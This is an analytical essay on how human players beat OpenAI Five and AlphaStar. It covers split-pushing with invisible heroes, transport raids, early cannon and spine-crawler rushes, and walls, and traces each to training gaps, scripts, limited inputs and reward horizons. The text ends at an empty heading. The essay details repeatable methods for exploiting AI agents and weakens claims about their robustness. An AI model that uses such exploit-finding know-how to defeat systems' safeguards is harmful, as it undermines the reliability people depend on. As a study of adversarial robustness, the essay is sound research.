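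This is the clearest exploit anyone found in OpenAI Five. The team repeated it ten times against the same policy. A live game with ten heroes does not unfold the same way twice, so the team could not have done this by copying its earlier moves. The method must have relied on something general in how the bots played. It also used two specific weaknesses. The bots did not deal with invisible heroes, and they did not return in time to protect the Ancient.

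It is less certain that the strategy would have failed against a strong human team. People sometimes beat each other by split-pushing, but good players buy items that reveal invisible heroes, and they know to return to base when their Ancient is in danger. Against them, the players in the side lanes would probably have died more often, and the final attack would usually have met a defence. The team that beat OpenAI Five may also have been excellent, but OpenAI Five had won its last four series against professional teams without losing a game, so general skill alone is unlikely to explain its ten straight losses.

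The streak also gives a rough estimate of how exploitable the policy was. A strategy that won 74% of the time would win ten games out of ten only about once in twenty attempts, so this one's true win rate was probably higher. If exploitability is measured as the best strategy's win rate minus 0.5, OpenAI Five's was probably at least 0.24, out of a maximum of 0.5. This estimate somewhat favors the humans because it uses the best streak of the weekend, but there may also have been a better strategy that nobody had time to find.

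### Was there an easy exploit?

GamesBeat quotes Greg Brockman as saying that the community had catalogued every one of OpenAI Five's weaknesses, but that nobody had found any "easy-to-execute exploits" like those that spoil hand-programmed game bots. He thought this gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust and hard to subvert.

He was right that beating OpenAI Five was not easy. In a single evening in 2017, non-professionals claimed all 50 prizes for beating the one-on-one bot. In the Arena, about 15,000 people played over more than three days and won 42 games between them, and most of the winners held the game's top rank. The ten-win method also took more effort than leading a line of creeps around the map. Five people had to coordinate across three lanes for perhaps half an hour or more while avoiding opponents that were very good at killing them.

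An exploit can be reliable even if it is hard to carry out. The team with the ten-game streak kept winning once it had learned its method, and the bots had no way to adjust from one game to the next. This makes it difficult to share Brockman's confidence about robustness. Needing five skilled people and a weekend of practice would not deter someone with a serious reason to defeat such a system.

It is also unclear how hard the method was, because hardly anyone had time to learn it. The average team played just over two games. According to GamesBeat, the average player spent two and a half hours in the Arena, though one person spent nearly 30. OG's N0tail had thought his team would need about fifty games to start winning very reliably. If the Arena had stayed open another month, weaker teams could have studied the ten-win team's games and tried to copy them. Their results would have shown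 whether the method needed players rated 6,500 or just patience. OpenAI closed the Arena on the Sunday night as planned and did not open the system to the public again.

Packt Hub also quotes Brockman complaining about the critics. He said that when the bots lost to professionals in 2018, people blamed a lack of strategy, so OpenAI trained them for longer, and that now the bots were losing 0.7% of games to the entire internet, people blamed a failure to adapt. He had reason to be annoyed, as the system had improved enormously in eight months. But the 0.7% (0.6% in the final count) is an average over thousands of teams, nearly all of which had no method that worked, so it doesn't show how OpenAI Five did against people who had found a weakness, as the ten-game streak does.

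Before the Arena, gwern proposed that if the world's Dota players, working together, could not drag the bots into a long game or find some cheese, one could safely conclude that OpenAI Five was very good. This was a fair standard, and by it the result was mixed, since almost everyone failed but one team succeeded completely. In a tweet that ONE Esports quotes, Brockman called the scripted parts of the system "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but he thought the bots could still learn to deal with invisibility.

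## Why did OpenAI Five fall for these strategies?

The team with the ten-game streak split-pushed, escaped by turning invisible and destroyed an Ancient that the bots were slow to defend. OpenAI Five may have struggled with this because such play was rare in its training games, hand-written scripts controlled some of its decisions, its inputs omitted some information, or its reward favoured short-term gains. No published experiment isolates any of these causes. Berner and colleagues tested many changes to the training, but they rated the resulting networks by their games against 83 reference agents, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five. Those games might not have revealed whether a change made the bots better at stopping human split-pushers.

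### Gaps in the training games

By OpenAI's count, OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself by the time it played OG. The latest version of the network controlled both teams in 80% of those games and faced an older version in the other 20%. OpenAI included the older versions to prevent "strategy collapse", its term for the forgetting that pure self-play can cause.

Berner and colleagues describe how the system picked its past opponents. Every ten iterations of training, or roughly every ten minutes, a snapshot of the network joined the pool. The run had passed 220,000 iterations by April 2019, which makes about 22,000 snapshots if OpenAI kept them all. Each snapshot *i* had a quality score qᵢ, and its chance of selection was

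pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / (sum of exp(qⱼ) over all snapshots j)

A new snapshot started with the highest score in the pool. If it beat the latest version, its score stayed the same. If it lost, its score changed as follows, where N is the number of snapshots and η is 0.01:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ)

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often each snapshot plays. A snapshot that plays twice as often loses half as many points per defeat, so the average rate at which its score falls depends only on how often the latest version beats it. Suppose the latest version always beats snapshot A but beats snapshot B only half the time. After an average of 200 games per snapshot in the pool, A's score has fallen by about 2 and B's by about 1. If they started with equal scores, A is now about 2.7 times less likely to be chosen than B.

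The rule favored old opponents that could still win, but it could only draw on strategies that the network had already used. If no version ever split-pushed the way the Arena team did, the rule could not have brought that strategy into training. If an early version tried something similar but did it badly and always lost, the rule would have made that version appear less often. OpenAI Five also had no exploiters, the agents that AlphaStar's league trained to look for such gaps.

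The other source of variety was randomisation. The training games varied the heroes, their items, and properties such as starting gold and armour. Early versions of the network always lost to the monster Roshan and learned to stay away, so OpenAI set Roshan's health anywhere between zero and the normal amount. Roshan was then sometimes easy to kill, and the network could learn that killing it was worthwhile.

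OpenAI made the remaining change because the bots, at one stage, preferred to stay together in a single lane and fight anyone who came. Berner and colleagues call this a local minimum, meaning a way of playing that small changes only make worse, although a very different one would be better. Staying together brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources of the other two lanes. OpenAI therefore assigned each hero to a random subset of lanes and penalised it for leaving them. According to OpenAI's June 2018 announcement, the penalty stopped at a randomly chosen point in the game.

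This was the closest that training came to practice against opponents who spread out. It may have had little effect, because a test with the lane assignments switched off showed little difference. None of the randomisations Berner and colleagues list targeted invisibility or defending an empty base. In nadipity's Reddit session, a user suggested teaching the bots about wards and invisibility in special practice scenarios. Susan Zhang of OpenAI replied that the team had tried several randomisations of that kind, but the example she gave was randomising Roshan's health.

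The Wire's *Dota Redux AI Played Complex Video Game Against Human Pros and Lost* observed that the five bots seemed reluctant to split up in the matches they lost at The International in 2018. The final version was more flexible. According to Berner and colleagues, it moved heroes across the map more often than people do, and it avoided fights and gathered resources when behind. In nadipity's session, Przemysław Dębiak said its strategies were much more varied than a five-hero push.

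Dębiak also pointed out that self-play led the bots to greatly underestimate how well a five-hero push would work against people. They had learned what to expect of opponents by playing copies of themselves, which defended very well against it. Self-play could also have misled them about split-pushing. If the copies rarely slipped past a fight to attack an empty base, leaving the base empty would have seemed safe.

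Another user asked whether the network could switch from grouping up to split-pushing, since training changes a network in small steps. Zhang answered that the change might not be a large one, because nobody could measure how far apart the two strategies were inside the network. OpenAI therefore did not know whether self-play would have found strong split-pushing by itself with more time.

Other researchers have also blamed narrow experience. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper about fairness in games between people and AI, reports Mike Cook's warning that OpenAI Five could struggle with situations missing from its self-play, such as creep pulling or unusual line-ups. He added that its skill in team fights might make it look more competent overall than it was. *Diversity is Strength* (2023), which describes an AI system for a football game, attributes the weaknesses of OpenAI Five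 and AlphaStar to a lack of variety in how they respond, and considers both systems easy to exploit. "Easy" seems overstated, given how few games people won in the Arena. The lack of variety is more plausible, and it fits the ten-game streak, in which the bots kept responding badly to the same plan.

Narrow experience is a less obvious explanation for the trouble with invisibility. Riki was in the hero pool, so the network had faced invisible opponents very often, but it may have learned to deal only with its own way of playing him.

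### The hand-written parts

OpenAI Five relied on scripts to choose which abilities to improve, buy items, decide which items a hero kept ready for use, and steer the courier. Berner and colleagues say most of these scripts remained for historical reasons, since the project began with nearly everything scripted and handed actions over to the network one at a time. Each handover risked the network quickly learning never to use the new action, and then never discovering the few situations in which it helped.

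Each hero followed a fixed shopping list for lasting items such as weapons. For consumables, which disappear when used, the script kept a certain set in stock by replacing whatever the network used, and stopped buying them after a certain point in the game. nadipity confirmed that this included wards, so the network decided when and where to place wards but not when to buy them.

That division of labour may explain why the bots sometimes put four wards on the same spot. A hero can carry only a few items ready for use. According to nadipity, when the courier delivered an item a hero did not want, the hero often used it at once, especially if it had no free slot. Zhang also suspected that the bots dropped wards to make room for more valuable items. A person could have moved the wards into the backpack, which holds items that can't be used immediately, but a script controlled that too. OpenAI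 had trained the network to manage the backpack about as well as the script did, but removed this ability before the OG match because training had become unstable and the team suspected that the newer additions were the cause.

The network was also bad at placing wards, which no script controlled. In an early version, a single output determined both where a hero walked and where it put a ward, and heroes tended to drop wards in the direction they were going. OpenAI (August 2018) describes splitting this output in two so that the network could learn the tasks separately. This doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Dębiak said on Reddit that warding had been much better at the Benchmark in August 2018 than in the Arena, and he called the difference a mystery.

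Scripts also affected how OpenAI Five handled invisible heroes. Players need particular items, such as dust or sentry wards, to reveal an invisible hero, and good players buy more of these items when the other team has such a hero. OpenAI Five's network could not buy them itself and had them only if the script supplied them. Berner and colleagues do not say which consumables the script kept in stock. The bots may have lacked the right items, or had them and used them badly. In a long game, they could also have run out after the script stopped buying.

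In a tweet quoted by ONE Esports, Greg Brockman distinguished scripted weaknesses from learnable ones such as invisibility. The distinction is useful because self-play can't change a fixed list of items to buy. Dealing with invisibility, however, takes both learned and scripted skills. A network can learn to guess where an invisible hero has gone, guard the building the hero is likely to attack, and use dust at the right moment, but it can't learn to buy dust if a script controls purchases.

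This may be one reason why the weakness lasted so long. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reports that humans at the Benchmark used invisibility several times to escape fights with little resistance, and that OpenAI knew about the problem. The Arena team was still escaping the same way eight months later. The bots may have been slow to learn, or further training may not have helped much without the right items.

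The fixed item lists were probably not a serious weakness in most other respects. The network trained against randomly altered lists, a practice that grew out of the 2017 repairs, and Berner and colleagues found that it did well against people who bought a wide variety of items. Dębiak said that letting the network choose its own items had given promising results, but the team ran out of time to use this in the Arena. The scripts also can't explain why the bots returned too late to defend their Ancient, because the network controlled where its heroes walked and when they teleported.

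### What the network could not see

At every step, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers from the game's programming interface instead of looking at a screen. These covered every visible part of the map at once, which gave it an advantage over people, who have to move their view around. But the engineers had to choose what to include and write the code for it. nadipity said the engineers were far from using everything the interface offered, and sometimes took a long time to realise that they themselves were holding the bots back. In one case, they had not let the network see and attack a missile that one of the heroes fires.

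The network could receive information on at most 189 units. Jonathan Raiman of OpenAI explained in the session that when the map was crowded, the bots saw only the units closest to their heroes. A user joked that a hero who summons enough creatures could therefore become invisible. In fact each kind of unit had its own quota, according to Berner and colleagues, so creatures could not push a hero off the list:

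| Kind of unit | Maximum number in the input |
|---|---|
| Heroes | 5 per team |
| Creeps | 30 per team |
| Buildings | 21 per team |
| Wards | 30 per team |
| Couriers | 1 per team |
| Neutral creatures | 15 |

The cap on creeps is unlikely to have hidden a split-pushing team's attack. It could have done so only if the bots saw more than 30 enemy creeps, which is several waves. The list would then have left out the creeps farthest from any bot, probably those in an undefended lane, but the network also received a coarse map of 100 squares with the number of creeps in each.

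The bots' trouble with Shrapnel and Fissure looks more like a real gap in their inputs, although the best-known explanation came from a user, RogueCarpet, and not from OpenAI. RogueCarpet wrote in nadipity's session that the bots could not see where either spell was. Zhang's reply began "+1" and confirmed the general point about missing inputs, but gave no details about either spell.

OpenAI's documents suggest that RogueCarpet's explanation of Shrapnel was out of date. OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that the inputs had lacked Shrapnel zones "until recently". The final network received a 64-square grid around each hero that marked where such spells were active, and OpenAI improved these inputs in January 2019. The bots in the Arena therefore had some information about Shrapnel. The grid may have been too coarse to help much, or the network may still have reacted only to lost health, as it had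 before.

Berner and colleagues say that the network had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, and that it rated Earthshaker, the hero who casts the spell, lower than people do. PC Gamer describes a bot at the Benchmark that stood still when a fissure blocked its way instead of trying to escape. A bot trapped like this could easily die, but no account of the ten-game streak mentions either spell.

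Missing inputs are also a weak explanation for the bots' failure to anticipate hidden enemies. The user who complained that the bots reacted only to what they could see was guessing from recorded games, and Zhang answered that it was hard to compare how the network worked with human reasoning. When an enemy hero disappeared from view, the network still received the hero's last known position and the time since the last sighting. That was enough information to anticipate an attack on a distant tower, even if the bots rarely acted on it.

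The inputs also included the health of the bots' own Ancient over the previous two seconds, so they showed when someone was destroying the building the bots most needed to protect.

### Reward and time horizon

The training adjusted the network to earn as much reward as possible. A win or loss comes only after about 20,000 steps, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. OpenAI therefore used a shaped reward, which also gives points along the way for things that usually help a team win. Berner and colleagues list more than 20 items, including these:

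| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |

By the end of training, the five heroes shared all their rewards equally. Destroying an outer tower then gave the team as much reward as one hero earning 1,875 gold. The system also subtracted the other team's average reward, so losing a tower lowered a team's reward by as much as destroying one raised it. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play. After half an hour, destroying an outer tower was worth about 0.5, while winning was still worth 5.

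The bots therefore lost reward for every tower that a split-pushing team destroyed. Two-thirds of that loss came gradually as the tower lost health, before it fell. Their reward depended on buildings as well as kills.

The shaped reward was an imperfect guide to winning. While repairing a failed change to the network, a member of the team replaced 128 of its learned numbers with zeros and found that the new version beat the old one about 55% of the time. Berner and colleagues think that training had missed this improvement because the reward barely changed. This flaw could also have affected how the network learned to deal with split-pushing, but the improvement was small and there is no evidence connecting it to that strategy.

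In the first OG game, all five bots were attacking a tower when a few human heroes arrived to save it. Most of the bots chased the heroes a fair distance from the tower just before it fell. The chase did no harm on that occasion and may even have been right, but split-pushers can use the same behaviour to draw the bots away from a building.

The network might also have cared too little about the distant future. Its training multiplied a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step until the reward arrived. A reward *k* steps away therefore counted γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. Adding up these weights over all future steps gives 1/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the length of a step, T, turns this into a time called the horizon:

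H = T / (1 − γ)

OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second, so the time between its actions, T, was 0.133 seconds. With a discount factor γ of 0.9997, the horizon H is 0.133/0.0003, or about 443 seconds. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight halves with about every five minutes of delay. A reward 443 seconds away counts for 37% of its full value.

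That value of γ comes from the version that OpenAI announced in June 2018. The training run that produced the Arena version started with a much shorter horizon and finished with one of 14 minutes:

| Version | Horizon | Weight of a reward 90 seconds away | Weight of a reward 10 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in June 2018 | 443 seconds | 82% | 26% |
| Final training run, at the start | 60 seconds | 22% | less than 0.01% |
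| Final training run, at the end | 840 seconds | 90% | 49% |

Berner and colleagues took a network trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training it with different horizons. Networks with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest tested (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains became smaller. A short horizon may therefore have contributed to the poor long-term play of the 2018 versions.

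A short planning horizon is a weak explanation for the Arena losses. Raiman said in nadipity's session that, by a preliminary assessment, the bots committed to particular towers and other objectives 60 to 90 seconds ahead, which is a short time in a 45-minute game. That estimate comes from extra outputs that predicted which enemy buildings a hero would help destroy. OpenAI trained those outputs to predict only two minutes ahead, so they could hardly have revealed a longer plan, and the figure is better read as a minimum. It also covers only attacks, not how far ahead the bots planned their defence.

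Even a horizon of 60 to 90 seconds should often be long enough for the bots to see an attack on the Ancient coming and send a hero home. At the final setting, a defeat 90 seconds away counted almost as much as an immediate one. A defeat half an hour away counted only about 12% as much, so the horizon might explain why the bots let a split-pushing team get ahead early on. But the bots lost shaped reward as soon as each tower fell, which reduced the need to look that far ahead. Dębiak had expected the bots to have trouble learning to move heroes between lanes early in the game, since this lowers their reward at first, and was surprised when they managed it.

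The horizon determines how much a future defeat counts, but the network still has to learn from its games which situations lead to defeat. If the copies of itself it played against rarely took advantage of an undefended base, a longer horizon would have done little to help it learn to return and defend.

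## How did human players beat AlphaStar?

### Ten wins and one loss

In its first matches against professionals, AlphaStar beat TLO five times on 12 December 2018 and, after another week of training, MaNa five times on 19 December. DeepMind kept the results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. MaNa played one more game during the broadcast, against a new agent, and won.

TLO was the easier opponent because he specialises in Zerg but had to play Protoss, the only race these agents could play. According to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019), he played about a hundred games to prepare but thought he was still below professional level with Protoss. MaNa normally plays Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

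The agent that lost in January had an army made up mostly of Stalkers, quick walking units that can shoot at ground and air targets. MaNa raided its base with two Immortals, heavier units that are very good against Stalkers, which he carried in a flying transport called a Warp Prism. He unloaded the Immortals at the edge of the base and started shooting. AlphaStar turned its army around to defend. When the Stalkers got close, MaNa picked up the Immortals and flew out of reach, and when the Stalkers set off again, he came back.

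MaNa gave up very little for each raid, while AlphaStar's army kept walking back and forth when it could have been attacking. Meanwhile, MaNa built a stronger force with more Immortals, then marched across the map and won. A viewer in gwern's live Reddit thread wrote that AlphaStar could not deal with the transport raids. Synced wrote that MaNa's Stalkers lured AlphaStar, but the live commentary it quotes, about Stalkers "continually coming back and forth", fits AlphaStar's Stalkers better.

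MaNa also kept an Observer, an invisible flying scout, in AlphaStar's base for much of the game. Liu (2021) argues in *Rethinking of AlphaStar* that this let MaNa see almost everything the agent was building and plan his attack around it. Good players also scout each other this way, so the Observer alone doesn't make the win an exploit.

The raids are a better candidate for an exploit. A strong human would have left a few Stalkers at home or built a flying unit to chase the transport, and would not have fallen for the same raid several times in a row. But MaNa won only one game this way and had no chance to try again, so the raids are at most a probable exploit.

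### Did the camera or AlphaStar's speed decide these games?

MaNa's win added to an argument about whether the ten earlier games had been fair. The December agents saw the whole visible map at once, but the January agent could see details only in the area under its camera. The January agent might have lost because it lacked the wider view, if that view was why the December agents won.

DeepMind thought the camera made little difference. Its internal ratings put both kinds of agent above 7,000 MMR, with the camera agent almost as strong as the other. But those ratings came from games between agents, and those agents may never have used raids like MaNa's. In a later, simpler test, Vinyals and colleagues found that using the camera moderately weakened agents trained only to imitate people. These agents beat the game's strongest standard bot in 96% of games without the camera and 87% with it.

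The other complaint was about AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind had pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than MaNa's 390 or TLO's 678. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) looked at when those bursts happened. In the second game against MaNa, his peak rate over five seconds was 615 actions a minute, compared with AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of his own units without giving them orders, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, when every action mattered.

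Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals and found nobody who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in each of its wins over MaNa. He concluded that this advantage was large enough to substantially influence the match. The ten wins are weaker evidence of good strategy than they first seemed, because an opponent who keeps losing battles to superhuman control may never get the chance to exploit a strategic weakness.

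Speed doesn't explain the loss. Liu lists roughly the same action rate for the January agent as for the December ones, so it probably still had its speed advantage when MaNa beat it.

Korzekwa offers three explanations for the loss: the camera was hard to control, the agent had too little training, or AlphaStar had always had flaws like this and MaNa finally found one. He favours the first two. The agent seemed unwilling to split its army, which is harder to do when it can look at only one place at a time. It had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. Agents with a similar amount of training had lost 94% of their games against those agents.

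The ladder games later that year make the third explanation more plausible. The final version of AlphaStar trained with a camera for 44 days, and at least two opponents still distracted its army with a transport. One of them used a Warp Prism and two Immortals, just as MaNa had. The camera may have made the problem worse, but more practice with the camera did not remove it.

### The anonymous ladder test

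In July 2019 Blizzard invited players on its European server to join an experiment in which they might face AlphaStar, and most agreed. Battle.net chose its opponents and maps in the usual way, and DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions, including camera movements, in any five seconds.

DeepMind tested three versions, each with a separate agent for Protoss, Terran and Zerg:

| Version | Training | Games per race | Result |
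|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar Supervised | Imitation of human games only | 30 | Above 84% of players |
| AlphaStar Mid | 27 days in the league | 60 | Within the top 0.5% |
| AlphaStar Final | 44 days in the league | 30 | Above 99.8% of players |

The players soon worked out which accounts belonged to AlphaStar. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that they noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind stopped testing AlphaStar Mid while its rating was still rising, and spread AlphaStar Final's games over several accounts to make it harder to spot.

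Some people recognised AlphaStar only after playing it. Korzekwa describes a game won by Lowko, a Dutch streamer. Lowko became suspicious near the end, when his opponent started dropping workers into his base to fight. The recording showed that the opponent had never used control groups, the shortcuts that nearly every good player uses to select units.

AlphaStar Final was much stronger as Protoss than as the other two races:

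| AlphaStar's race | Rating (MMR) | All games | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25–5 | 11–3 | 4–0 | 10–2 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18–12 | 4–4 | 4–3 | 10–5 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18–12 | 8–6 | 5–5 | 5–1 |

The 99.8% figure comes from comparing these ratings with those of about 90,000 people who had played enough to receive a league placement. It is not AlphaStar's win rate. Battle.net matched AlphaStar with very good players, and it won 61 of 90 games, or 68%.

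Vinyals and colleagues calculated the ratings from a model that Blizzard supplied. If AlphaStar has rating r and its opponent has rating s, then approximately

chance that AlphaStar wins = Φ((r − s) / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a rating difference into a probability. A lead of 150 points gives a 60% chance of winning. AlphaStar's rating is the value of r that makes its actual results most likely. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to TLO's last 200 games and got 6,334, almost identical to Battle.net's average of 6,336.

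By this model, TLO would win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. But the model uses only the difference in ratings, so its predicted win rate would be too low for a lower-rated player who had found a strategy that AlphaStar handles badly.

AlphaStar still had some mechanical advantages on the ladder, such as being able to select its own units outside the camera's view. Liu compared effective actions, which exclude repeated clicks that change nothing. Leaving out camera movements, the Protoss agent performed about 58% more of them per minute than its opponents. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits, thought the games felt fair. If Liu is right that AlphaStar still had an edge in execution, its losses are more likely to reflect weak strategy.

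### How AlphaStar Final lost 29 games

DeepMind published recordings of all 90 games that AlphaStar Final played, and Liu watched them and wrote a short description of each. One of the 61 wins is uninformative because the opponent left after a second.

Liu's tables also list the opponents' leagues. Grandmaster is limited to 200 players in each region, and Master is the league below it. Three players were unranked, meaning they had no current league placement, but Liu judged two of them to be as good as Grandmasters.

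| Opponent's league | AlphaStar's wins | AlphaStar's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 23 | 19 |
| Master | 38 | 7 |
| Unranked | 0 | 3 |

The next table sorts the losses by what the opponent did, according to Liu's descriptions. The first row covers games in which the opponent placed defensive buildings, or buildings that produce soldiers, in or near AlphaStar's base or first expansion early in the game. A game that fits more than one row appears only in the highest. "Conventional defeat" means that Liu describes nothing more unusual than better fighting, raiding or economic management.

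| What the opponent did | Losses | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Placed early buildings in or near AlphaStar's base | 14 | Protoss 8, 24, 29; Terran 1, 3, 8, 29; Zerg 11, 15, 20, 24, 25, 29, 30 |
| Set up a base or stronghold nearby (borderline) | 2 | Terran 13, 20 |
| Traded bases | 1 | Zerg 26 |
| Lured the army away with a transport | 1 | Zerg 22 |
| Walled off the entrance to the base | 1 | Zerg 27 |
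| Raided with Battlecruisers | 1 | Zerg 28 |
| Defended with invisible Lurkers | 1 | Protoss 28 |
| Blocked an expansion with a worker | 1 | Zerg 3 |
| Conventional defeat | 7 | Protoss 25; Terran 4, 9, 16, 24, 26, 30 |

Early buildings account for about half of the losses. AlphaStar also lost seven conventional games, in which its opponents used no tricks. Liu later learned that one of those opponents was the world's top player.

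All seven conventional defeats were against Grandmasters or unranked players. The seven Masters who won all did something from the other rows, as we would expect if weaker players needed to exploit a weakness. But the numbers are small, and seven losses picked at random from the 29 would include no conventional defeat about one time in nine.

This classification depends on one person's notes, which contain some mistakes. Liu labels one Zerg game as Zerg against Zerg but describes Terran units. A comment on a Terran game against Zerg mentions Disruptors, which only Protoss can build. Once the first mistake is corrected, Liu's results match the win totals that Vinyals and colleagues give for every match-up, so the results are reliable. However, another viewer might have disagreed about why AlphaStar lost some of the games.

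### Early buildings

The opponents used several versions of this attack. Protoss players built photon cannons, and Zerg players built spine crawlers, which work similarly. Terran players put bunkers next to AlphaStar's expansion or hid their barracks nearby so their first soldiers had a short walk to the fight.

The Protoss agent had learned to deal with an ordinary cannon rush. Cannons need power from a building called a pylon, and workers can destroy either one while it is under construction. In Protoss game 29, a Grandmaster changed the layout slightly by building two pylons in a narrow space and putting a cannon behind them. AlphaStar sent its workers to attack, but the buildings split them up, and they failed to destroy the cannon before it was finished.

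AlphaStar held on against the cannon with an Immortal and two shield batteries, buildings that restore the shields of nearby units, but it was already behind. Two of the opponent's Oracles, flying units that kill workers quickly, then killed all of AlphaStar's workers.

In Protoss game 24, another cannon rush by a Grandmaster used three pylons to block the way to a cannon, and AlphaStar lost its workers trying to stop it. In game 26, a Master tried a cannon rush that Liu describes as badly executed, and AlphaStar beat it. The two wins with an enclosed cannon are the closest the ladder games come to a repeated exploit of one particular agent. They fit the view of Dave Churchill, an AI researcher quoted by Scientific American, that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

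Any count of the attacks should include those that failed, like the one in game 26. Liu describes three more failed attacks, in Terran games 5 and 15 and Zerg game 23.

| AlphaStar's race | Early-building attacks | Opponent won |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 4 | 3 |
| Terran | 6 | 4 |
| Zerg | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 18 | 14 |

Opponents won 14 of the 18 games (78%) in which they attacked with early buildings, and 21% of the others. Battle.net tries to match players of similar strength, so someone who starts every game this way should still win only about half of them. At that rate, a player would win 14 or more of 18 games about once in 65 tries. The winners don't seem to have relied on speed, since they performed fewer effective actions per minute than AlphaStar in 11 of the 14 games.

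The true success rate was probably lower than 78%, because Liu was more likely to mention an early attack when it explained a loss than when AlphaStar easily defeated it. If the descriptions leave out six failed attempts, for example, the rate falls to 58%. Early buildings may not have decided every game in the group either. In Terran game 3, AlphaStar fought off the cannons but could not expand for a long time, and the opponent gradually pulled ahead.

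Poor scouting was part of the problem. The Zerg agent never scouted with a worker and relied on Overlords, slow flying units that often arrive too late. In Zerg game 29, it built an expansion without scouting while six Zerglings (small, fast fighters) and six workers were on their way to attack. The workers built spine crawlers in AlphaStar's base, which ended the game. The Protoss agent scouted against Terran and Zerg but usually not against other Protoss players, the only opponents who can build cannons.

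But scouting often did not help AlphaStar. In Protoss game 8, it saw that its Zerg opponent had not built a second base and three workers were leaving the first. A good player would have expected an attack, but AlphaStar did not react and lost to spine crawlers. In Terran game 29, it found its opponent's hidden barracks and still fell behind.

AlphaStar's agents, especially the Zerg one, therefore seem weak against early buildings. Using them may count as an exploit, but we can't tell from the ladder games because Liu has no comparable figures for the same players' games against humans.

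### Lurkers and a wall

In Protoss game 28, a Master-league player using Zerg defended with Lurkers, which attack while burrowed underground. AlphaStar had no detector, so it could not hit them. For several minutes it attacked, lost units, retreated and attacked again. It did not build an Observer, which would have revealed the Lurkers.

Liu takes this as a sign that AlphaStar could not reason from the rules of the game, and asks whether it had ever learned that invisible units call for a detector. But the weakness was narrower than never building detectors. According to his table, AlphaStar had an Observer in this game, lost it and never replaced it. The agent may have built the first one because people usually build one at that stage, without having learned when it needed another.

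An opponent who knew about this could have killed the Observer on purpose and then relied on Lurkers. A strong human would normally replace the Observer as soon as the hidden attacks began, so this would probably work much less well against people. But this was the only loss of its kind in the 90 games, and nobody tried it again.

In Zerg game 27, an unranked Terran player walled off the entrance to his base with supply depots, which Terran players need anyway to support a larger army. AlphaStar's units ran back and forth in front of the wall and did not get in. AlphaStar was ahead in the middle of the game but never used its lead to attack, and the opponent recovered and won.

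Liu thinks AlphaStar held back because it had not located the enemy base. It could have flown an Overlord over the wall to look for the base, or destroyed the depots. A capable human would have done one or the other, so this was an unusually clear mistake.

The Terran agent made a similar mistake in game 16, when its Hellions, which are fast vehicles, circled outside a blocked entrance. But a wall alone was not enough to beat AlphaStar. Terran players often build walls against Zerg, and AlphaStar's Zerg agent still won five of its ten games against Terran.

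Skill may also have played a part in the Lurker and depot games. Each winner had a higher rate of effective actions per minute than anyone else who played that agent. They might have won without the Lurkers or the wall, though AlphaStar's mistakes must have made winning easier.

### Raids, base trades and blocked expansions

Human players also used MaNa's method when AlphaStar played Zerg. In Zerg game 22, a Grandmaster kept AlphaStar's army occupied for a long time with a Warp Prism carrying two Archons, powerful units that attack with energy. In Zerg game 24, a Master first disrupted AlphaStar with a cannon at its expansion, then distracted its army with a Warp Prism and two Immortals. The weakness was therefore not limited to the Protoss agent that MaNa beat.

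In Zerg game 28, AlphaStar was close to winning when the opponent began raiding it with a Battlecruiser, a large flying warship that can teleport across the map. The ship killed workers and Overlords and escaped before AlphaStar could destroy it. The opponent used the time to build more Battlecruisers. Near the end, AlphaStar was sending Overlords, which have no weapons, straight at them. Battlecruiser raids also work against people, but few good players would respond by sending unarmed units at the ships.

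Zerg game 26 ended in a base trade, in which both sides ignore defence and race to destroy each other's buildings. AlphaStar had the larger army, but the opponent destroyed buildings faster and protected his own. In Liu's illustration of a base trade, AlphaStar has units worth 135 on the game's supply scale and its opponent has 38. AlphaStar's soldiers wandered the map without finding the opponent's remaining buildings, and AlphaStar did not build a new one of its own somewhere safe.

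In Terran game 20, AlphaStar's opponent exploited the rule that Terrans cannot build on creep, the living carpet that spreads from Zerg bases. He covered one of AlphaStar's expansion sites with it. AlphaStar kept trying to build there, and Liu shows such failed attempts spread over almost four minutes. A person would have read the error message and built elsewhere, or cleared the creep first.

In each of these games, AlphaStar repeated an action that had just failed. Korzekwa noticed the same thing in recordings that players shared during the summer, in which AlphaStar blocked its own units in with buildings and stuck to tactics that were not working. An opponent who recognised this could repeat a successful trick and expect it to keep working for the rest of the game.

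### What a rematch might have shown

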